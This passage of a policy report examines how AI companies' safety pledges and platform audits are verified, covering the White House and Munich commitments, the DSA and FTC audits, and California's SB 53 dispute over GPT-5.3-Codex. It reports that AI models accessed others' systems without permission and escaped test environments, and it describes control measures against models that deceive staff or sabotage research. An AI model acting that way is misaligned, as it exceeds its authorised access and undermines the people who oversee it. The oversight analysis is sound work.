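Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that published no safety evaluations broke that commitment. On the other seven, a company could do everything it had agreed to and still score zero if it published nothing about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the commitments were public and high-profile and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency.

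That is a good argument for criticising companies that stay silent, but their silence is not evidence that they broke a promise. This matters most for model weights, because a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief. Some disclosure is evidently possible, since each of the three indicators was met by at least one company. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats without explaining how to evade it. Even so, the 17 per cent figure measures how much companies published about security, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would have lowered the figure.

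The graders were also inconsistent in scoring promises that did not apply to a company. Companies that make no audio or image models got full credit for marking AI-made sound and pictures, which helped push the average for that commitment to 92.2 per cent. Yet some companies that largely do not develop models got zero for protecting model weights. A "not applicable" score would have removed both distortions, and a separate "not shown" score would have distinguished a lack of published evidence from evidence of failure. Without these scores, the 53.3 per cent is best read as the share of indicators on which the graders either found enough published evidence or decided that nothing was required. The share of promises kept could be well above or below that figure.

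### The Munich accord on election deepfakes

In February 2024, 27 AI and social media companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord at a security conference in Munich. They promised to limit deceptive AI-made election content, such as a fake recording of a candidate. The accord's eight commitments included assessing AI models for election risks, labelling AI-made content, educating voters and telling the public what the companies were doing.

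The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), a review by an American law and policy institute, used three sets of company responses. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner asked the signatories what they had done, and 85 per cent gave some information, covering an average of 75 per cent of their commitments. That September the companies could submit progress reports for publication on the accord's website, and in December the Brennan Center sent its own request. Fewer than half of the companies responded each time, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center.

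The reviewers rated each company on each commitment as "met", "partial" or "not met or no information", and left out commitments that did not apply. For example, they did not expect ARM, which designs processors, to have rules for election posts. A company got the top rating if it described specific actions covering most of the examples in the accord. For the overall results, the reviewers used each company's best rating from the three sets of answers.

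The Brennan Center's reviewers took the companies' written claims as true and did not check them against outside evidence, according to its appendix on the method, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). This was reasonable because the reviewers had no access to the companies' records and the signatories had not agreed on any audits or common measures. It also meant that a more detailed letter could raise a company's rating. In its progress report, Google wrote that it supported "media literacy efforts", and the reviewers rated its work on public education "partial". In its reply to Warner, Google listed election information panels, support for a fact-checking fund and spending of €25 million, and the reviewers rated the same commitment "met". The Brennan Center's review describes the €25 million as a contribution to the fact-checking fund, but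 its appendix describes it as money for media literacy programmes, and without an audit a reader cannot tell which is correct.

In 65.5 per cent of the lowest ratings, the company had not submitted a report, and in the other 34.5 per cent, its report did not mention the commitment. Anthropic told Warner about seven of the eight commitments but omitted public education, and on that commitment it received the same rating as a company that had done nothing. The reviewers never used evidence to rate a promise as broken, and they were unlikely to, because their method relied on companies to report their own failures.

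Companies that stayed silent broke one promise in the Munich accord, because they had agreed to be transparent with the public. Their silence justifies a low rating on transparency, but it is much weaker evidence that they failed to assess their models or train their moderators.

Some answers were too vague to check. X told Warner that its "safety teams remain alert" to attempts to manipulate the platform, but did not describe how they would detect AI-made content. The Brennan Center concluded that outsiders often could not verify even the substantial progress that some companies reported.

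### Testing the labels on AI-made content

Outsiders can test the promise to mark AI-made content. The White House signatories agreed to develop ways of marking AI-made sound and pictures, and the Munich signatories agreed to label AI-made election content. Several platforms made broader promises in 2024. TikTok's *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024) announced that the app was starting to automatically label AI-made content that users uploaded from certain other platforms.

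Labeling an AI-generated picture depends on two companies. The company whose AI makes the picture attaches a hidden, machine-readable note to the file that marks it as AI-generated. When someone uploads the file, the social media platform has to read the note and show a label. The best-known format for the note is Content Credentials, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

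In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms label AI-made content. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, with 55 per cent. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but none made elsewhere, despite its promise the year before. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own AI. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

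In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram did better than before. The IPTC, the standards body whose vocabulary all three companies use in their notes, analysed which files each platform missed.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Which notes it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of OpenAI's and Google's, none of Meta's |
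| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Some of Meta's; it apparently did not read Content Credentials |

The failures resulted from the formats the companies used. OpenAI and Google both put their notes in Content Credentials, but in different versions, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. Meta put its note in an older part of the file that LinkedIn did not check. The IPTC recommends that AI companies write the note in both places, which would also spread the use of its own standard.

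The percentages therefore depend on which AI tools the tester chooses. LinkedIn recognised the output of two of the three companies, so it would score 67 per cent if each company supplied a third of the files. It would have scored zero on a test with only Meta's pictures and 100 per cent on a test without them. Neither figure would show what share of the AI-made pictures on LinkedIn carry a label, because nobody knows which tools its users prefer, and some tools add no note. Uploading only AI-made files also cannot reveal false alarms, so a platform that put an AI label on every photograph would get a perfect score.

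The test was still fair to the platforms in that Indicator knew how it had made every file, and most of the files came from large companies that had promised to mark their output. A platform that misses these files is unlikely to catch a forger who avoids those companies' tools.

### Full marks, missing labels

Wang and colleagues gave Google, Meta and OpenAI 100 per cent on the commitment to mark AI-made content. Less than a year after the cut-off for those scores, Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own AI tools. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the White House commitment covered marks, detection tools and work on common standards, but did not require social media platforms to display labels. A company could earn its points by truthfully publishing that it marked its pictures and had joined the standards group,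 even if a platform showed those pictures without a label.

Only a test could reveal that mismatch, because each company described only its own part of the system. In March 2026 Indicator also found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos made on meta.ai, although Meta sits on the steering committee of the group that promotes them. The graders had counted work with that group as evidence for one of the four indicators on marking.

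The White House signatories also agreed to develop tools for checking whether a company's own AI had made a file. In August 2026 Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the detectors. The graders' method could have shown that a company offered a detector, but not that a reporter could fool it.

Scoring companies on their disclosures, however, covers much more than testing does. Wang and colleagues compared 16 companies on 30 points, including security practices that no outsider could test without breaking in. They also found promises too vague to test, such as "protecting children". Indicator's tests covered one promise on five platforms, and the results will go out of date whenever a company changes its file format. It makes sense to use disclosures to find out what a company says it does, and then to test whatever an outsider can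 access.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies signed a new pledge at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. All except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had signed in 2023 but did not sign the new pledge.

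Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that before the new pledge, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. In the pledge, the companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits.

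| Promise | What outsiders could check | What would take inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Robust controls to monitor models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and to ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Confirmed break-ins after 29 September 2026 | Monitoring records and undisclosed incidents |
| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and problems are fixed | Whether the company has named the team and described its powers | The problems the team found, and when the company fixed them |
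| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | The auditor's name, the scope of its work and its report, if published | Whether it saw enough evidence and could report bad news |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed | The members and their known ties to the company | The reports and the committee's minutes |

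Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces embarrassment and no penalty under the agreement itself. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. The signatories left open the possibility that the measures could later become law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the pledge was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

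Even a confirmed break-in might not prove that a company broke its promise about hacking, although that promise looks the easiest to disprove. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the companies as promising controls "to ensure that their models do not hack". A company could argue that it had promised controls with that aim, not a perfect result. It could also dispute whether the access was "unintended".

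The outside assessment is the main improvement on 2023, when nobody had the job of checking. But the assessor has to judge only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do, so a weak control that works as designed would pass.

The companies also did not define who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that an assessor might have helped design the controls it reviews, or might accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. He adds that two companies could meet the same pledge with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the pledge's text clearly lacks a definition. The pledge also does not require a company to publish the assessor's name or findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have already given some outside evaluators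 access to their internal systems, but the pledge does not specify how much access is enough.

Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies report what they have done six months after making such commitments, which for this one would be the end of March 2027. By then, each company could at least name its assessor and the members of its board committee, state which models and controls the assessor examined, and say how many problems remain unresolved, all without revealing how its defences work.

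## Audits ordered by regulators in the United States and Europe

Regulators have ordered outside checks on stricter terms than those of the 2026 White House pledge, which lets AI companies choose their own outside assessors and decide what those assessors examine. Since 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, has required Facebook to get outside assessments of how it protects users' privacy. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and the first reports came out in late 2024.

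### Facebook's first privacy assessments

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Their settlement became a binding 20-year order in 2012. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's page *FOIA Cases*, the order barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much access it gave other companies to users' information, or what it did to check those companies' privacy protections. A false public statement on either subject could therefore lead to a fine.

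Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), subject to the FTC's approval. PwC had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, such as staff training, and explain why they suited the company. It also had to certify that the controls worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information.

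PwC's certificate depended heavily on what Facebook said about itself. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) describes such reports as attestations, in which managers assert that their programme is adequate and the assessor gives an opinion on that assertion. According to IAPP, such an assessment, unlike an audit, certifies only that the company meets a standard it set itself. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, criticised FTC staff who confused the two in public, Gizmodo reported. In MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, a congressional staffer complained that assessors checked whether new employees had to attend training, but not whether those employees followed the rules afterwards.

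### Why Facebook passed during the Cambridge Analytica transfer

Between 2014 and 2016, Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a quiz app that also collected information about its users' friends. PwC's 2017 assessment of Facebook's privacy controls covered February 2015 to February 2017, overlapping with that period. PwC concluded that the controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to a redacted copy that EPIC (2018) obtained.

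Facebook knew by then that the consultancy had improperly obtained the data, but the public copy does not show whether Facebook told PwC. If it did not, an assessor relying mainly on management's statements was unlikely to find out.

Even a fully informed assessor might have passed the programme. The FTC (2019) later alleged that Facebook's settings let apps collect information about a user's friends, many of whom did not know. PwC could therefore have found the controls working as Facebook had designed them, even though that design let apps collect the friends' data. The FTC also alleged that Facebook did too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules. Testing what those apps did with the data would have revealed more than reviewing Facebook's procedures.

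Google also signed an agreement with the FTC, and less than a year later the agency sued it for breaking the terms. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Google was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. PwC was Google's assessor too, and had given it a clean report in 2012, according to MLex. The press exposed the problem in both cases, though two failures are too few to show how often such assessments miss violations. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when it negotiated the Facebook settlement, told MLex that "we probably would write them differently" now.

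PwC did criticise Facebook in 2019, after the scandal, for mismanaging the privacy training that the order required, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. By then the FTC had reopened its investigation.

### A stronger assessor

In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook and a new order, which took effect in 2020. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests itself, and may not rely primarily on what managers say, according to the FTC (2019). The order also forbids Facebook to mislead the assessor, and the FTC can both approve and remove assessors. Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before releasing it.

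Facebook hired the consulting firm Protiviti, which reported "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme in July 2021, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Protiviti had examined only the first six months under the new order, and Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) described the report as a first step in a long process. Protiviti was much more critical than PwC had been in 2017. The new rules for the assessor probably contributed to this, but Protiviti was also judging a new programme against more demanding requirements.

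In May 2023 the FTC used Protiviti's findings to argue for an even stricter order. Its staff cited the "sheer number of total gaps and weaknesses", according to WSGR Data Advisor (2023), a law firm's publication. The agency proposed banning Meta, formerly Facebook, from making money from the data of users under 18. The proposal would also have barred Meta from launching or changing a product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps.

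Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) answered that the company had already worked intensively on the assessor's findings. The FTC had also cited coding errors, including some in Messenger Kids, Meta's messaging app for children. Meta said it had found and fixed these itself, then told the FTC and users about them. Courthouse News reported that all three FTC commissioners voted to proceed, although one, Alvaro Bedoya, published reservations.

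The public still cannot judge who was right because the FTC blacked out the details of the gaps. An archived case docket (FTC, 2025) lists filings up to March 2024 but no final decision.

### How the EU's yearly audits work

The Digital Services Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to hire an independent auditor at least once a year, at its own expense, to assess whether it complies with the Act. The auditor may not have sold related consulting services to the company in the previous 12 months, and its fee may not depend on the result.

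Auditors grade each obligation "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and normally add an overall opinion. They can also decline to reach a conclusion. If a grade is not fully positive, they must recommend what to change. The platform must then publish the audit and a response to the recommendations.

The obligations in the EU's Digital Services Act include assessing the risks a service creates for society (Article 34), reducing those risks (Article 35), protecting minors (Article 28) and giving researchers data (Article 40). The Act does not separately require a platform to keep the promises in its press releases, so an auditor has a reason to check a promised feature only if the platform relies on it to meet one of the Act's obligations.

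KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in the system appearing to work well.

| | Published in 2024 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 (Snapchat) |
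| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 (Stripchat, a pornography site) |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 (Facebook and Instagram) |
| Obligations graded positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations graded positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations graded negative | 11% | 6% |

Most overall opinions were negative even though platforms failed few individual obligations, because one failure is generally enough to make the overall opinion negative. The improvement in the last three rows is also less certain than it looks, because the percentages exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. A platform's worst problem can therefore be left out if its auditor declines to grade it.

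Auditors also graded in different ways. Wikipedia had no negative grades in the first round and the highest share of them of any service in the second. But its auditor graded whole articles of the law, and KPMG counted each grade once for every obligation in that article. X received no negative grades in the second round, yet its auditor gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations the European Commission, the EU's executive, had under way. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram faced the same difficulty and gave no overall opinion.

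Snapchat's results show that a good audit doesn't prove that safety features work. Auditors gave Snapchat no negative grades in 2025, but eight of its 11 features failed in the test of four platforms that began that December. Both results can be right because the auditors graded legal duties over an earlier period, while the testers tried features that Snap had announced.

### Auditors who decline to judge

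In the first round of audits under the Digital Services Act, the accounting firm EY skipped 14 of the Act's provisions when it audited Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025). Both firms skipped provisions on protecting minors, assessing and reducing risks, and giving researchers access to public data. The European Commission was investigating the platforms on these points, and EY reasoned that the Commission might hold significant evidence the auditors had not seen.

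Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 allows this. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so it could not blame the company for withholding evidence. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) traces the practice to guidance from an industry group whose members include EY, KPMG and Deloitte. Albert suspects that auditors worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

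X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow that guidance. It gave X negative grades on its risk assessment and on its measures to reduce risks, although the Commission was investigating both. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but, among other failures, did not give it to FTI. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might disagree with them.

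X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO withheld its opinion on any matter the Commission was investigating. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU rules require it periodically to protect independence. X may have had other reasons for the change, but any auditor can see that it might lose a client by writing a critical report. Of the 19 platforms in both rounds, only X and AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, changed auditors.

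A strict auditor does not guarantee a change either. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), the auditor FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in 2026, for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its site, saying this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that reasoning, but Pornhub kept its policy.

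### Missing benchmarks

The Act uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" without giving numbers. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not offer legal interpretations, so it copied the text of the law as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions. Meta counted certain complaints as handled on time if it dealt with them within 72 hours. It considered someone to be "frequently" posting illegal material once they had seven violations in a year, and the first penalty was a 24-hour block. Holznagel thought this surprisingly lenient, but he could criticize it only because EY disclosed the definition in its audit.

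Without its own criteria, an auditor can miss a failure that users notice. Article 38 requires platforms to offer a feed that does not use a person's profile. Campaigners had complained that Meta's version did not stay on after users chose it, but EY did not mention this as a problem. An auditor whose criteria required the choice to last could have tested it on a phone. Holznagel found few signs of such testing in the reports. EY gave no assurance about how YouTube's algorithms worked.

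The problem is worst for the duties to assess and reduce risks. In the second round, only 32 per cent of platforms got a fully positive grade for the first duty and 30 per cent for the second. KPMG attributes the many grades of "positive with comments" to the broad wording of these duties and says auditors need more guidance. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the first assessments and audits seldom specified the data and methods behind their conclusions.

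The Commission has started to fill the gap for child safety. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their practices with them, according to Scott and Jahangir. Meta said it had "fully integrated" the guidelines. Auditors and outside researchers can now test that claim against a published standard.

### Enforcement over researchers' data

Article 40 could help outsiders do some of this checking themselves. Researchers who meet its conditions have a right to publicly visible platform data, such as the number of likes or comments on a post, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Vetted researchers can also ask for internal data through national regulators.

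In the second round of audits, no platform received a negative grade on Article 40, although auditors did little testing and left some questions open because of investigations. The Commission reached different conclusions at about the same time. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced in October the preliminary finding that neither company was giving researchers adequate access to public data. In December, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, including those on researchers' access.

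By July 2026 X had produced a compliance plan, which the Commission accepted, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). On 30 November 2026 the Commission closed two parts of its investigation into Meta but continued others, including those on deceptive advertising and the visibility of political content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The newspaper does not mention researchers' access, so it is unclear whether the Commission is still pursuing that finding.

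Three days later the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. It said the risk had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk reports. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists evidence from public sources, Meta's answers and complaints from national regulators, but does not mention the audits. In the first round of audits, EY gave no opinion on Facebook's risk assessment.

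### The American and European systems compared

| | FTC order of 2012 | FTC order announced in 2019 | DSA, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Facebook chose and paid the assessor; the FTC approved it | The company still chooses and pays, but the FTC can remove the assessor | The platform chooses and pays; the law limits other business ties |
| Criteria | Whether Facebook's privacy controls gave "reasonable assurance" | A more detailed privacy programme, which the assessor must test | The Act, often as the platform defines its terms |
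| Publication | No duty to publish; redacted copies came out through information requests | The same | The platform must publish the report, but may redact confidential parts |
| Consequences | The FTC could seek penalties for breaking the order | The same, and the FTC has tried to tighten the order | The platform must answer recommendations; the Commission can fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

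On paper, the 2019 order gives the assessor the most protection from the company it examines, because the company cannot keep an assessor the regulator wants removed. It also has the clearest rule against relying on management. The European system's main advantage is that audit reports are published, which also makes its faults easier to see. Holznagel could list the provisions EY skipped at Facebook, whereas MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* had to rely on a partly blacked-out copy of Protiviti's report.

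Regulators in both the United States and Europe are slow to penalize firms after a bad audit report. The FTC's $5 billion penalty followed a press scandal, and its attempt to act on Protiviti's findings was still undecided in the archived docket. In Europe, KPMG counted 15 investigations by January 2026. Three had ended, one with a fine and two with binding commitments. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In the first round of audits, AliExpress's auditor had given no conclusion on whether the company had met its duties to assess and reduce risks.

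### What companies fixed

Audits have a better record on routine compliance than on scandals. Protiviti found that Facebook had introduced checks that people consented before it used facial recognition on them, and had adopted rules against using phone numbers given for account security to target advertisements. Test accounts could hardly have confirmed either change. However, the order required such protections, so Protiviti's main contribution may have been to confirm that they were in place.

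In Europe, platforms introduced clearer contact points and support for more languages, though often only midway through the audit year. Between the first and second rounds, the share of negative grades for explaining moderation decisions to users fell from 26 to 5 per cent, and the share for manipulative design fell by about the same amount. A Commission official told MLex that auditors had carried out the first round "diligently" and that many companies were correcting their own faults.

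Some grades improved, but negative grades for telling people promptly what happened to material they had reported, and how to challenge the decision, rose from 15 to 43 per cent. Some of the changes in grades may be due to new auditors or the addition of four platforms, so these changes are weaker evidence than a specific repair that outsiders can check.

By the end of March 2027, Meta must let Facebook and Instagram users in the EU reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and let them explain an appeal and attach evidence. Meta made these commitments, which became binding on 30 November 2026, after the Commission's own investigation. EY had skipped the main rules on both reporting and appeals in its first audit of Facebook.

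The audits will soon extend to ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified it as a very large search engine, which gave OpenAI four months to prepare for the DSA's strictest rules (Gayed, 2026, *EU Tags ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox for Toughest DSA Tier*). Unlike evaluators invited by AI companies, ChatGPT's auditor will have a legal right to all relevant data. But the auditor will check compliance with the DSA, and will review OpenAI's other safety promises only where they overlap with that law.

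## California's frontier AI law and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Since January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which were previously voluntary. In these published rules, each company states which dangers it tests for and which safeguards each level of danger requires. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex.

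### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and more had joined by the next summit, in France in February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. If it could not stay below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. The companies had until the summit in France to publish their frameworks.

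Checking whether a company has published a framework takes a few minutes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks. Z.ai, which had signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, had not. The institute also urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish "a full safety framework", and its reviewers gave the company an F in that category.

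It is harder to tell whether companies stayed within their limits, because each company wrote its own and could change them. A company that missed the deadline or ignored its own thresholds faced criticism but no penalty.

### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any developer that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company doesn't have to publish how much computing power it used, so outsiders may be unable to confirm that the law covers a particular model. From 2027 a state agency must review these definitions every year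 and consider whether outsiders can verify which developers meet them.

California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the risks of using models inside the company. The law lets each company set its own thresholds and choose which safeguards to promise.

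With each new model, the company must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The system card that AI companies already publish with a model can serve as this report. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years. They also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models.

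SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Unlike the similar ban in Facebook's 2012 settlement, California's ban applies to every developer the law covers, whether or not it has faced enforcement action before.

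The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not silence or punish these employees when they have reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or their managers. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

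Only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty, which may not exceed $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue, a far smaller share than the maximum fine under the EU's Digital Services Act. SB 53 does not specify whether a breach that lasts 30 days counts as one violation or 30.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. A California Assembly analysis lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and added the good-faith defence. Another Assembly analysis describes a version that would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether companies followed their frameworks. The final law does not require these audits, so the state depends largely on what companies publish or report, and on what employees and watchdogs notice.

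### The missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to reach that level. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was more cautious, stating that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out. OpenAI therefore treated the model as High and activated "the associated safeguards".

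For a model at that level, the framework requires protection against theft and against misuse by customers. It also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. Misalignment here means the model works against its developer, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research. This matters inside an AI company because staff may give a model access to code and systems that customers never use.

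The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards against misalignment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI answered that its framework did not require them for this model. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a High cybersecurity rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

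| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI must have the safeguards | When it uses a High-rated model widely inside the company | Only if the model also has long-range autonomy |
| Support in the framework | The list of required safeguards mentions internal deployment but not autonomy | The description of the risk, in the next column, includes the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
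| Support in the system card | OpenAI rated the model High and called its internal monitoring inadequate for a formal safeguards report | OpenAI had no evidence that the model had long-range autonomy |
| What else has to be true | Internal use was large-scale, and OpenAI's other safeguards did not meet the High standard | OpenAI's indirect tests were good enough to show that the model lacked autonomy |

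### Which reading fits the text?

The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better. The framework lists risks in one column and safeguards in another, and the autonomy condition appears only in the risks column. OpenAI included a different condition, "large-scale internal deployment", in the safeguards column, so it could have added autonomy there too. The reading also predates the dispute, since *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, also said that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

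OpenAI's reading is still possible. The column on risks describes both a rise in ordinary cyberattacks and a model that gets around OpenAI's own controls. The misalignment safeguards are evidently meant for the second danger, and the autonomy condition is attached to it. A separate table, on research topics, has an entry for long-range autonomy that calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report on any model rated High or Critical in any category. OpenAI could argue that this requirement applies only to models with long-range autonomy, because it appears in that entry. Taken literally, the requirement would cover every High-rated model, which is more than the Midas Project claimed.

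The framework also lets OpenAI take a model's limits into account without adding a condition to the list of safeguards. In a safeguards report, which sets out how a model could cause severe harm and what would prevent it, OpenAI can argue that the model is "not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously". OpenAI could therefore have accepted that the rule applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and tried to show in such a report that the model was too limited to be dangerous, but it read the rule as not requiring a report.

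### How autonomous was the model?

OpenAI's reading helps the company only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and the evidence in the system card is mixed. The model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios that simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for the previous Codex model. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

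Other results support OpenAI's position. Irregular, a security company, gave the model a set of challenges that required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes stopped early, often because it gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model did not show long-range autonomy.

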